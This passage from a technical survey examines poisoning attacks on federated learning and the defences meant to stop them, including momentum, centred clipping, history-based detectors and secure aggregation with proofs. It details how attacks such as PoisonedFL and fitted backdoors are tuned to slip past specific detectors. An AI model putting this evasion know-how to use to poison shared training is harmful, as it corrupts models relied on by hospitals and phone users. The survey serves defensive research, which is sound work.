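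Whether an aggregation rule blocks the trigger step depends on who supplies the batch. If the attacker reverses the gradient, the reversed updates have to get past the rule, and a malicious minority would probably fail. With a clean trigger, the honest consensus is itself the damaging step, so a rule that returns that consensus will apply it. Robust aggregation may therefore lead attackers to prefer clean triggers, despite the advance knowledge these require.

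FLTrust is also a partial exception here. The attacker wants the trigger gradient to oppose the validation gradient. If the root dataset resembles the validation data, g₀ will point in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient, and FLTrust will give no weight to updates that oppose g₀. If every score is zero, the server should skip the round.

But FLTrust wouldn't prevent overshooting. In the earlier example with a loss of 15w², the server's gradient has the same length and direction as the client's, so FLTrust gives the client full trust and the step overshoots just as far.

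A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could repeat the federated experiment with each rule in place of the sum, raise the malicious share from 1% to 40%, and give each client many examples instead of a single image. The attacker should know which rule the server uses and be able to choose between one large update and many small ones. Researchers should report both the accuracy before the trigger and the single-step drop, because a rule that merely slows learning could otherwise look like a good defence.

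## Aggregation rules and detectors that use several rounds

As the privacy noise example showed, a push too small to notice in one round can outgrow the noise over many. A hidden shift of 0.05 per round adds up to 50 over 1,000 rounds. Researchers call an attack time-coupled if its deviation is small in each round but points the same way over many rounds. A memoryless rule is unlikely to detect such an attack.

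### The damage comes from a steady direction

A Little Is Enough, the attack that keeps its updates within the spread of honest ones, is time-coupled even though it has no explicit rule for keeping its direction. It shifts each weight by a multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation, and those standard deviations change slowly. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) found that the cosine between the shifts of successive rounds on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

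Reversing the sign of the shift every second round kept the shifts as large as before, but the model, protected by a trimmed mean, now trained normally. Nearly all of the attack's harm therefore came from the shifts accumulating over rounds.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an attack that optimises its updates separately in each round. On MNIST, again with a trimmed mean, the attack reversed the sign of only about 10% of the entries in its updates from one round to the next during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. Later it reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

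### Why the server has to remember who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that memoryless rules can't fully defend against such attacks. For any such rule there is a training problem, even a simple convex one, on which

expected loss − lowest possible loss ≥ constant × δσ² / μ

Here δ is the malicious share of clients, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so longer training doesn't remove the error. With δ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, the fraction is 2 when μ = 0.1 and 20 when μ = 0.01.

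As a simplified example, suppose 100 clients each send one number per round. If all of them are honest and each sends 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, the correct average is 1. If instead 80 honest clients always send 0, while 20 malicious ones share out about ten 10s per round among themselves, the correct average is 0. A rule that uses only the numbers receives the same mixture in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. A server that records who sent what can tell the cases apart within a few rounds, because in the second case every 10 comes from the same 20 clients.

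The theorem applies to any method whose result would stay the same if someone reshuffled the clients' names in every round. This includes memoryless rules, and also servers that remember only their own previous combined updates.

The result guarantees only that each rule fails on some problem, not that it fails on every task. It also assumes that the same clients stay malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the malicious group can change in every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, with or without memory. In the example, every client would then take a turn sending the 10s. The researchers suggest registering participants in advance, so that a malicious client can't keep returning under new names.

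### Worker momentum

The simplest way to give the server a client's history is to have the client send a running average of its gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues call this worker momentum. Client i computes

new mᵢ = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × old mᵢ

and sends mᵢ. With β = 0.9, the current gradient counts for 10%, the previous one for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on.

Averaging reduces independent noise but leaves a constant shift unchanged. After enough rounds, the standard deviation of the noise falls to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) of its original value, which is about 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99. A malicious shift of 0.5 standard deviations, which hardly stands out in one round, becomes about 2.2 standard deviations of the averaged noise at β = 0.9 and about 7 at β = 0.99. This makes the shift much easier to counter with an aggregation rule such as the median or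 Krum.

An attacker who knows about the momentum can shrink the shift to 0.5 times the new, smaller standard deviation. The shift is then as well hidden as before, but less than a quarter as large. So momentum probably helps mainly by limiting how large a shift an attacker can hide.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum combined with a suitable robust rule does converge. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient after T rounds with n clients is at most about

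√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + δ) )

which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Malicious clients still slow training down. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, the second bracket rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so the server needs 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their examples from the same source. This is realistic for a company that splits one dataset across its own machines, but much less realistic for hospitals or phones.

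### Centred clipping

The rule that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend alongside momentum is centred clipping. Ordinary clipping limits how far an update may lie from zero. Centred clipping limits how far it may lie from the previous round's combined update v:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

Suppose the five clients from the earlier example send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −5, v was 1.05, and the clipping radius τ is 0.5. The four honest deviations from v are small and cancel out. The server clips the fifth from −6.05 to −0.5, so the result is 0.95. One client in five can move the result by at most τ/5 = 0.1 in a round.

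Centred clipping keeps every update in some form, so unusual honest clients still influence the model. One experiment tested this on a version of MNIST in which half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. It used 16 clients, with one image per client in each round and no attacker. With the median or Krum, the model reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because gradients from the rarer classes always looked like outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

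In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, centred clipping with momentum stayed very close to attack-free accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack. Momentum also improved most of the other rules. The formal guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker. It holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and it contains a constant of 4,000, which the researchers say they did not try to reduce.

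The rule's centre, the last combined update, is also its weak point, because any client that knows the learning rate can calculate it from the models the server broadcasts. Özfatura and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks wasted part of the clipping radius because they built their malicious updates around the current honest average, which has moved since the previous round.

Suppose the honest average has moved by 3 since the last round, and an attacker adds a harmful shift of 4 at a right angle to that movement. The malicious update is then 5 from the centre. With τ = 1, clipping reduces the harmful shift to 0.8 and the honest movement to 0.6. If the attacker starts from the centre instead, it can send a harmful shift of 1, which passes unclipped and contains no honest movement.

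Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, does this and points the shift at a right angle to the previous combined update. That direction turns slowly when clients use momentum, so the malicious shifts stay aligned from round to round. The averaging therefore helps this attack, although it hinders others. With a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous combined update, compared with only 0.2 for the honest average, so by that measure the honest clients looked like the outliers.

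With 5 of 25 clients malicious and β = 0.99, the attack reduced centred clipping's accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. On FMNIST, a simpler dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy fell by 5% to 7%. Özfatura and colleagues also found that combining a small clipping radius with strong momentum could stop a model from learning when clients held different data, even without an attacker.

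The proposed remedy is to make the centre harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their updates agree with the previous combined update, then forms small groups that each mix clients with high and low agreement. It clips the groups' averages one at a time, moving the centre after each. With β = 0.9, this method came close to attack-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both the new attack and the older ones.

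### Adding up each worker's gradients

In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) keep each worker's gradient history on the server, where malicious workers can't falsify it. Their method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It picks a reference worker whose sum is close to the sums of more than half of all workers, removes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference, and averages the current gradients of the rest. It runs this check over a short window and a long one.

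After T rounds, the summed updates of honest workers differ by an amount that grows with √T, while the sum of a constant bias grows with T. If the bias in each round is r times as large as the honest noise, its sum overtakes the accumulated noise after about 1/r² rounds. This takes about 11 rounds when r is 0.3 and about 1,100 when r is 0.03.

The experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers, 4 of them malicious. The windows were 1 and 6 epochs long. Without malicious workers, accuracy was 91.7%. The variance attack in the table is A Little Is Enough with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

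| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Zeno | Malicious workers caught by SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attack | 91.75% | 21.43% | 33.42% | All |
| Reversed gradients | 92.08% | 22.00% | 22.40% | All |
| Wrong labels | 92.44% | 31.93% | 91.66% | None |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.42% | 29.43% | 77.27% | None |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.26% | 21.44% | 74.46% | None |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tracked a worker that behaved honestly for the first half epoch and then began the variance attack. Its distance from the reference grew like an honest worker's until the attack began, then grew linearly, and the server soon caught it. Its earlier honest behaviour therefore gave it little protection once it began a sustained attack.

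In a separate test, SafeguardSGD caught none of the workers that sent old gradients, but they did so little harm that accuracy hardly changed.

The last row is an attack that the researchers designed against their own method. Each malicious worker reverses its gradient and scales it to 0.6 of its length, which keeps its sum within the threshold. If an honest gradient is g, six honest workers and four malicious ones average (6g − 2.4g)/10 = 0.36g, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. SafeguardSGD removed nobody and was therefore taking a plain average, so the loss of accuracy was small more because the attack was weak than because of anything the detector did in that run. But the threshold did limit the attack's strength, since at a scale of 0.7 the server began to catch some of the workers and accuracy no longer fell. On the harder CIFAR-100, the undetected attack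 left accuracy at 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under the first four attacks.

To set the thresholds, the operator must first run the task on a worker known to be honest. Like the proof for worker momentum, the method also assumes that honest workers see the same kind of data. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals would send gradients that always differ from the others in the same direction, so the sum of its gradients would move steadily away from the other workers' sums, just as an attacker's does.

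Removal is permanent in the basic version. In another version, the server readmits everyone at regular intervals and starts again, so workers with temporary faults get a second chance. This version also works when malicious and honest workers swap identities every 6 epochs, and it still performed well under the variance attack.

### Comparing a client with its own past

FLDetector avoids the problem of the unusual hospital by comparing each client mainly with itself. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the server predicts each client's next update from its last one, with the same kind of correction for the change in weights that FedRecover uses. If a client last sent 1.0, the estimated second derivative is 2 and the weight has since moved by −0.1, the prediction is 0.8. An honest client might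 send 0.85, while one that reverses its gradient might send −0.8. The server divides each client's prediction error by the total for all clients, averages the result over recent rounds, and looks for a separate cluster of clients with high scores.

In RECESS, a method by Yan and colleagues, the server actively tests clients. It takes a client's last gradient, scales it to norm 1, changes its direction slightly and sends it back as if it were the new combined gradient. An honest client applies it and computes a fresh gradient from its own data. This gradient should still point roughly the same way. The researchers expect a malicious client's gradient to change direction more, because typical attacks calculate their updates from other clients' updates.

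With S for the cosine between the test gradient and the answer, and ‖g‖ for the norm of the answer, the client's abnormality is

−S × ‖g‖ if S is negative, and −S / ‖g‖ otherwise

Each client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses 0.1 times the abnormality of each answer. An answer with norm 2 and cosine −0.5 has abnormality 1 and lowers the score by 0.1, so ten such answers exclude the client. The score rises only after about ten good answers in a row. The penalty is gentle because the server weights each client by e raised to its score. A client with a score of 0.1 still has 41% of the weight of a client with a score of 1.

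The CIFAR-10 tests used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' gradients, and for the tailored attack in the table they also knew the server's aggregation rule.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust | DnC | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.05% | 65.82% | 63.41% | 64.09% | 65.54% |
| A Little Is Enough | 64.36% | 62.43% | 61.89% | 60.47% | 60.85% |
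| Min-Max | 37.09% | 27.23% | 52.29% | 55.79% | 62.02% |
| Tailored to the rule | 22.76% | 29.70% | 46.36% | 46.14% | 60.43% |

RECESS did far better than the other defences against the two attacks that optimise their updates in each round, and it did almost no harm when there was no attack. Against A Little Is Enough, where the harm comes from accumulation, it did slightly worse than three single-round rules. Its advantage in these tests therefore came from detecting clients that behave erratically, rather than clients whose harm accumulates gradually.

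Colluding clients could also recognise the test by comparing what they received, because every client receives the same model in an ordinary round, but each receives a different gradient in a test. They could then answer the test honestly.

### An attacker who never changes direction

PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, is designed to keep working even if a defence weakens it in every round. At the start, the attacker picks a plus or a minus for each weight of the model, at random and without regard to the loss. From then on, all malicious clients push every weight in its chosen direction. The attack relies on a model losing accuracy when it moves far enough in almost any random direction.

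The attacker adjusts only the size of the push. It uses the last change in the global model to estimate how large honest updates are for each weight, and gives its own updates the same proportions. To check whether the attack is working, it counts how many weights moved in the direction it chose for them over the last 50 rounds. In a model with 10,000 weights, chance alone would give about 5,000 matches, so a count above roughly 5,120 would be strong evidence that some of the push is getting through. If the count is lower, the attacker assumes that a defence is filtering its updates and multiplies their size by 0.7.

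All of this requires only the global models. The attacker doesn't need to see honest updates or know which defence the server uses.

The standard setting had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and a tenth of them took part in each round. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

| Defence | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
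| Median | 34.47% | 34.32% | 54.55% | 90.01% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.68% | 35.22% | 49.04% | 90.00% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.75% | 34.63% | 44.76% | 90.00% |
| FLTrust | 34.83% | 34.21% | 34.25% | 88.81% |
| FLAME | 37.52% | 35.43% | 37.31% | 80.12% |
| FLDetector | 34.47% | 37.75% | 90.01% | 90.00% |

FLTrust, which held up best in the XFED tests, failed badly here. FLDetector fully blocked several older attacks but gave no protection against two of the attacks in the table. Across five datasets, PoisonedFL had its weakest effect against FLAME on the shopping dataset, where it raised error from 12.25% to 28.09%.

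The A Little Is Enough attack had almost no effect in these tests, although it had reduced the accuracy of a model protected by median aggregation to 21% in the SafeguardSGD experiments. One likely reason is that 4 in 10 workers were malicious there, compared with 1 in 6 clients here.

PoisonedFL exposes a weakness in comparing clients with their own past updates. A client that always pushes the model in the same direction is very predictable, so its updates closely match FLDetector's predictions. RECESS would probably also fail to flag it. The test gradient is a slightly altered copy of the client's last gradient, and the next malicious update has the same signs, so the cosine similarity between the two would be high. SafeguardSGD compares clients with one another, so it should have a better chance of detecting such a client, but it may also remove honest clients with unusual data. These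 studies do not test RECESS or SafeguardSGD against PoisonedFL.

The obvious countermeasure is to look for clients whose signs are suspiciously constant. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, then adapted the attack to flip a small random fraction of the signs each round. They report that the adapted attack evaded the detector and was almost as effective as the original.

However, an operator would notice PoisonedFL in other ways, because accuracy declines during the attack and the model's weights move unusually far from their starting values. Checking accuracy or the total change in the weights could therefore let the operator stop the attack before the model became useless.

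### Attacks fitted to the detector

Yang and colleagues take a more general approach. They start with the malicious update the attacker wants to send and move it towards the average of the honest updates, until its distance from every honest update is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. They search for the smallest such move, to preserve as much of the attack as possible. Against FLAME, which groups updates by angle, they instead rotate the update and shorten it to pass the clipping step.

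Their tests of detectors used backdoors. With 5% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, an existing distributed backdoor succeeded 13% of the time against FLAME, while the fitted backdoor succeeded 75% of the time. In the FLDetector tests, the attacker knew neither the honest clients' gradients nor the defence. The backdoor succeeded 25% of the time with 5% of clients malicious, 72% with 10% and 89% with 30%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed normal. An attacker who knew about FLDetector might do better.

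They also tested momentum combined with a rule that averages the most tightly grouped updates. In the CIFAR-10 test, 20% of clients were malicious and the attacker knew both the rule and the honest gradients. The backdoor succeeded 91% of the time without momentum, 81% at β = 0.9 and 71% at β = 0.99. Momentum lowered the success rate, as the theory predicts, but not nearly enough to stop the attack.

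Yang and colleagues also claim to break centred clipping. With 10% of clients malicious and a clipping radius of 10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11%. But their formula clips each gradient around zero instead of around the previous combined update, and these tests don't include worker momentum. The result is therefore evidence against ordinary clipping with a loose bound, and the relocated attack of Özfatura and colleagues is better evidence against the original method.

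### Would history expose an accumulative phase?

None of the attacks in these studies prepares a model for a later trigger batch, so we can only infer how these defences would handle an accumulate-then-trigger attack.

If one client supplies the whole drift, its updates are probably large enough for a single-round rule to catch. Data from earlier rounds becomes useful when many clients share the drift. In the earlier example, 20 clients each shift one weight by 0.02, while honest values have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each client's shift is 0.4 standard deviations in one round, about 1.7 with momentum at β = 0.9, and about 5.6 at β = 0.99.

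That calculation covers only the one weight that matters, which the server can't identify in advance. SafeguardSGD measures distance over all weights, so noise in the others can hide the drift. With 10,000 weights, an honest update has noise of norm 5 and the drift is 0.02, so the ratio r is 0.004. The drift would overtake the noise only after about 62,500 rounds, whereas Pang and colleagues needed 1,000 steps, and in some runs 200. By the same rule of thumb, a drift smaller than about 3% of the noise in a client's update would stay hidden for 1,000 rounds. Pang and colleagues don't report r for their attack.

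The drift may not keep a constant direction, because the attacker recalculates it at every step. If the best direction turns as the model changes, the malicious sums would grow more slowly than linearly while the fragility kept building up. Measuring the cosine between successive drifts, as Özfatura and colleagues did for A Little Is Enough, would show whether the direction changes.

FLDetector and RECESS seem less promising against accumulate-then-trigger attacks. Most of each accumulative update imitates the honest gradient, so predictions based on a client's last update should be about as accurate for an attacker as for an honest client. If the drift changes slowly, the last update already contains most of it.

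Judging clients over many rounds can help the attacker at the trigger step. If clients with a good record send one reversed gradient, SafeguardSGD counts it as a single term in a sum over hundreds of rounds. In RECESS, these clients enter the round with full trust, and one bad answer would lower it only slightly. A server that uses these methods would still benefit from a single-round rule alongside them.

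With a clean trigger there is no malicious client to find, but momentum and centred clipping might make the step smaller. In the earlier example with a loss of 15w², one step raised the loss from 15 to 60. If the clients use momentum with β = 0.9 and their running averages are near zero, the server receives a gradient of 3 instead of 30, so the weight moves from 1 to 0.7 and the loss falls to about 7. This benefit disappears if the operator raises the learning rate tenfold to make up for the slower start. The more common form of momentum is equivalent to making that increase. Centred clipping limits how far the combined update can change from one round to the next, so it would limit the effect of a sudden jump in all the clients' gradients.

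The convergence proofs do little to rule out such a jump, because they bound averages over many rounds. If the squared gradient is 0.01 in 9,999 rounds and 100 in one, the average is still only about 0.02. Allen-Zhu and colleagues likewise guarantee a good model only in a constant fraction of the rounds, and an attacker who waits for the right moment needs a bad model in just one of the remaining rounds.

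All of these methods also need clients that take part in more than one round. In the simulation of Pang and colleagues, each image acts as a client, and training passes through the 50,000 images twice, in 1,000 batches of 100. Each client would have only two updates in its history, too few for any of these defences. Hospitals that take part in every round would build up a full record, although differences in their data would make it harder to interpret. Phones would leave almost no record, and an attacker with many of them could spread the accumulative phase across them so that none contributed more than once.

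## Defending when the server cannot see individual updates

Most of the federated defences described so far need a server that can read each client's update. Many systems prevent this because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) gives the example of a model trained on text messages, where the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user recently typed. The paper proposes secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates, which shows that somebody typed a word but not who.

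*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how Google's phone keyboard combines secure aggregation with clipping and noise. The phones clip their own updates because the server can't inspect them individually.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. The three clients from the recovered-offset example (A and B honest, C malicious) might agree on the masks (7, −2) for A and B, (−5, 9) for A and C, and (3, 6) for B and C.

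| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | + (7, −2) + (−5, 9) | (3, 7) |
| B | (0, 1) | − (7, −2) + (3, 6) | (−4, 9) |
| C | (−4, 3) | − (−5, 9) − (3, 6) | (−2, −12) |
| Sum | (−3, 4) | (0, 0) | (−3, 4) |

Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to take any value. The masks therefore completely hide the difference between the malicious update, which had norm 5, and the honest ones, which had norm 1.

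If B's phone loses its connection before sending its masked update, the masks of A and C no longer cancel. Clients prepare for this with secret sharing, which *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) calls a fundamental building block of these protocols. To share the secret 5, a client picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x, and gives the other clients its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two of them can work out the line and recover the secret, but one alone learns nothing about it.

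A malicious server could also defeat this privacy by inventing clients, as Gilbert (2022) points out in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*. If the server secretly runs both B and C, it knows every mask in A's message and can remove them.

### Which defences stop working

Secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that it can't prevent clients from submitting harmful updates. It also removes most of the server's ways to detect them. The server can't compute a median, trimmed mean or Krum score, or compare each update with a trusted gradient as FLTrust does. It also can't clip or reject individual clients' updates.

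The server also has no per-client histories, which rules out SafeguardSGD, FLDetector and RECESS in their normal form. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound that covers any server that keeps only combined updates, so time-coupled attacks can always leave a lasting error on some problems. Worker momentum doesn't help, because the sum of the clients' running averages equals the running average of their summed updates. After an attack, FedRecover and Crab would have no stored client updates to work from.

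The federated experiments of Pang and colleagues fit this setting unusually well, because their simulated server adds up all the updates and at most clips the total, which is about all a server can do under plain secure aggregation. Secure aggregation does make the attack harder in one way. To use the recovered offset, the attacker must know the other clients' current updates, but the masks hide these even from someone who breaks into the server, so the attacker would have to estimate them.

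### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

A server can still limit the norm of each client's update by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its update without disclosing it, and then proves that the committed update's norm is below the limit. Commitments can be designed so that their sum is a commitment to the sum of the updates, which lets the server also check that the total matches what the clients committed to.

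The proofs make messages much larger. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with a model of 262,000 weights sends 75 MB to prove a bound on the Euclidean norm, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving a bound on the maximum norm takes 51 MB. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues timed RoFL at 278 seconds for a model with 62,000 weights and 4,742 seconds for one with 818,000, though they were comparing it with their own system.

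Later designs mainly reduce waiting and cope better with cheating. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares its system with five earlier ones. The table shows Armadillo and three of the earlier systems, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of weights.

| System | If a client disrupts the protocol | Message rounds per update | Client's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
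| EIFFeL | Continues | 4 | dn² |
| RoFL | Aborts | 6 | d log n |
| ACORN-robust | Continues | 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients | d log n |
| Armadillo | Continues | 3 | d, plus the size of a small committee |

If a system aborts the round when a client misbehaves, one malicious client can waste the whole round. With EIFFeL, each client's work grows about 100-fold when the number of clients rises from 100 to 1,000. Armadillo needs about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust, but finishes up to 8.9 times faster because the server waits for fewer replies.

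Armadillo guarantees that malicious clients can affect the sum only by choosing their own updates within the permitted range. This guarantee requires the server to follow the protocol, and the chosen parameters allow at most 5% of clients to be malicious and 5% to drop out. Tests of aggregation rules commonly assume a much stronger attacker, who controls 20% to 40% of clients.

### Permitted updates can still add up

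A valid proof shows that the norm of one update in one round is within the bound. It does not limit how far the model can drift over many rounds. Suppose the bound is 1.5, and in each round 80 honest clients send (1, 0) and 20 malicious clients send (1, 0.4). The malicious updates have norm 1.08, so all the proofs are valid. The average update is (1, 0.08), so with a learning rate of 0.1 the malicious clients shift the second weight by 0.008 per round, or by 8 after 1,000 rounds.

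The proofs also do not show how the total will affect the current model. In the earlier example with a loss of 15w², all 100 honest gradients would pass a bound of 1, yet the combined step would quadruple the loss. Every update in a clean trigger batch can therefore have an honest proof.

In principle, a proof could cover many rounds. If commitments can be added together, the server can sum one client's commitments over 1,000 rounds and require a proof that the hidden sum is close to the average client's sum, which the server can calculate from the totals. In the example, the malicious sum is (1000, 400) and the average is (1000, 80), so the gap is 320, compared with 80 for an honest client. This would work much like SafeguardSGD without showing the server any client's update, but it would have the same problems with noise and with honest clients whose data are unusual. None of the systems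 described here does this.

### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Another approach is to compute the median or Krum without anyone seeing the inputs. The simplest version uses two servers that don't collude. A client splits each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, for example 0.8 into 5.3 and −4.5, and sends one to each server. The servers then work together to compute the result from the shares.

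*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) runs Multi-Krum this way. In its basic design, one server learns the distances between clients' updates, and hiding them requires a third independent server. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) has the clients hold the shares instead, so it needs only one server, but that server also learns the distances. It requires more than two thirds of the clients to be honest, and each client's communication grows with dn², where n² is 10,000 for 100 clients.

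Another option is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so that decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating on the originals. *Lancelot* (2024) applies it to Krum, Multi-Krum and the median, but these rules require a lot of comparing and sorting, which is slow on encrypted numbers.

Kasyap and colleagues avoid most of that work. Their servers jointly create a secret random number r, and clients multiply their encrypted updates by it. The servers compute differences or distances under encryption, then decrypt only the results, which are still multiplied by r or r². Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order, so the servers can sort the decrypted values with little computation and pick the same clients as ordinary Krum would. They also check each other's calculations against the clients' commitments. Decryption requires every server,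 so one honest server can block a manipulated result, but training stops if any server goes offline.

The table gives the communication with two servers and a model of 100,000 weights.

| Clients | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.026 GB | 0.061 GB | 0.110 GB |
| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.132 GB | 0.824 GB | 3.220 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.263 GB | 2.257 GB | 13.030 GB |
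| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.527 GB | 5.924 GB | 26.180 GB |

Krum compares every pair of clients, so the amount of data it needs should roughly quadruple when the number of clients doubles. The last figure only doubles, and Kasyap and colleagues don't explain why. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, Krum with 100 clients and an 11-million-weight network would need about 1.4 terabytes per round. The norm check needs far fewer resources. With 200 clients, it took 0.18 seconds per client and 2.9 seconds per server, compared with 8.4 and 6.1 seconds for ELSA, an earlier two-server system.

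The masked results still reveal the relative sizes of the differences between clients' updates. Suppose two clients' updates differ by 0.2 in one weight and 0.6 in another, and r is 50. The servers see 10 and 30, so they learn that the second difference is three times the first. Since the same r applies to every weight in a round, the trimmed mean could show them the pattern of differences between clients, except for its overall scale. The design adds small random offsets to protect r, but these must be too small to change the order, so they can't hide large differences.

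In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed near 90% under the Trim attack and a backdoor, though accuracy is a poor measure of whether the backdoor worked. A rule makes the same choices under encryption as it would without it, so an encrypted version of Krum or the trimmed mean has all the weaknesses of the original, including vulnerability to small coordinated drifts.

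### Totals for small groups

A less demanding compromise is to run secure aggregation separately in small groups, so that the server sees one total per group and can take the median of the group averages. Clients do not have to supply proofs, the server needs no new cryptography, and each client needs fewer masks (4 instead of 99 for 100 clients in groups of five). A limited search found no study that tests such groups as a defence against poisoning, so the figures below are only calculations.

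Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random. With groups of five, about 42% of the groups contain a malicious client, so most groups are usually clean and the median is reliable. With groups of ten, about 67% do, and the median may fail. Smaller groups are safer against poisoning, but an individual update is easier to guess from the total of five updates than of 100.

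If the groups stay the same, the server can also keep a history for each group. One malicious client's drift is harder to detect in a group's history because four honest updates dilute it. A drift of 0.4 standard deviations in a single client's update shifts the average of five by only about 0.18 of that average's standard deviation, so detecting it would take about five times as many rounds.

### Checking the server's work

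Lesaignoux and colleagues (2026) come closest to a complete audit of a robust rule, but their server reads all the updates in plain form. The proofs show other clients and outside auditors that the server applied the rule honestly, without revealing the updates to them. Combining this with secure aggregation remains future work.

Clients scale their updates to a standard length and publish commitments to every weight and to the original length. The server adds up the scaled updates and measures the angle between each update and that sum. It rejects updates if the cosine of this angle falls below a threshold, and averages the rest at their original lengths. It then proves that the angles, the decisions and the average are correct. The researchers chose this rule because it needs little more than sums, products and simple comparisons, whereas the sorting behind a median takes a lot of computation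 to prove.

The published record doesn't show which clients the server rejected, or how many. This denies attackers feedback they could use to get just above the threshold, but an honest hospital with unusual patients might never find out that its updates are being rejected.

The tests covered label flipping, A Little Is Enough, Mimic, Min-Max and two similar attacks, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. With this rule, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points across three datasets, compared with 4.1 for Krum and 2.8 for the median, a difference from the median too small to matter. FLAegis, the same team's earlier method, lost only 1.8 points but is impractical to prove. SafeFL, the detector by Dou and colleagues, lost 21.9 points on average and collapsed under several attacks, which supports the earlier doubts about its published results.

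Measured on a virtual machine, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models, Lesaignoux and colleagues give estimates for a faster machine:

| Weights | Clients | Time to create the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
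| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds |

These times apply to every round, so even in the smallest case, the proofs alone would add about 30 hours over 1,000 rounds. A few hospitals might accept that, but a phone service probably wouldn't.

No experiment included an accumulate-then-trigger attack, and training lasted only 10 or 30 rounds. The angle test would probably miss a gentle accumulative phase. In the example with 20 malicious clients, the update (1, 0.4) has a cosine of about 0.95 with the sum, which is above the 0.903 threshold used in the timing tests. The server would therefore include the update, and the auditors would receive a correct proof that it had done so.

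### What the server can still check

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but not their total, so checks on the combined model still work. Without knowing who sent what, the server can clip the total, test it on a copy of the model before use, probe the model for fragility, and roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

A server without labelled data would have to ask the clients to evaluate the model. Their scores can reveal something about their data, and *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which a client could use to show whether the new model meets a threshold without sharing the exact score. Malicious clients could still choose evaluation data that gives the answer they want, so the server would need something like a majority vote.

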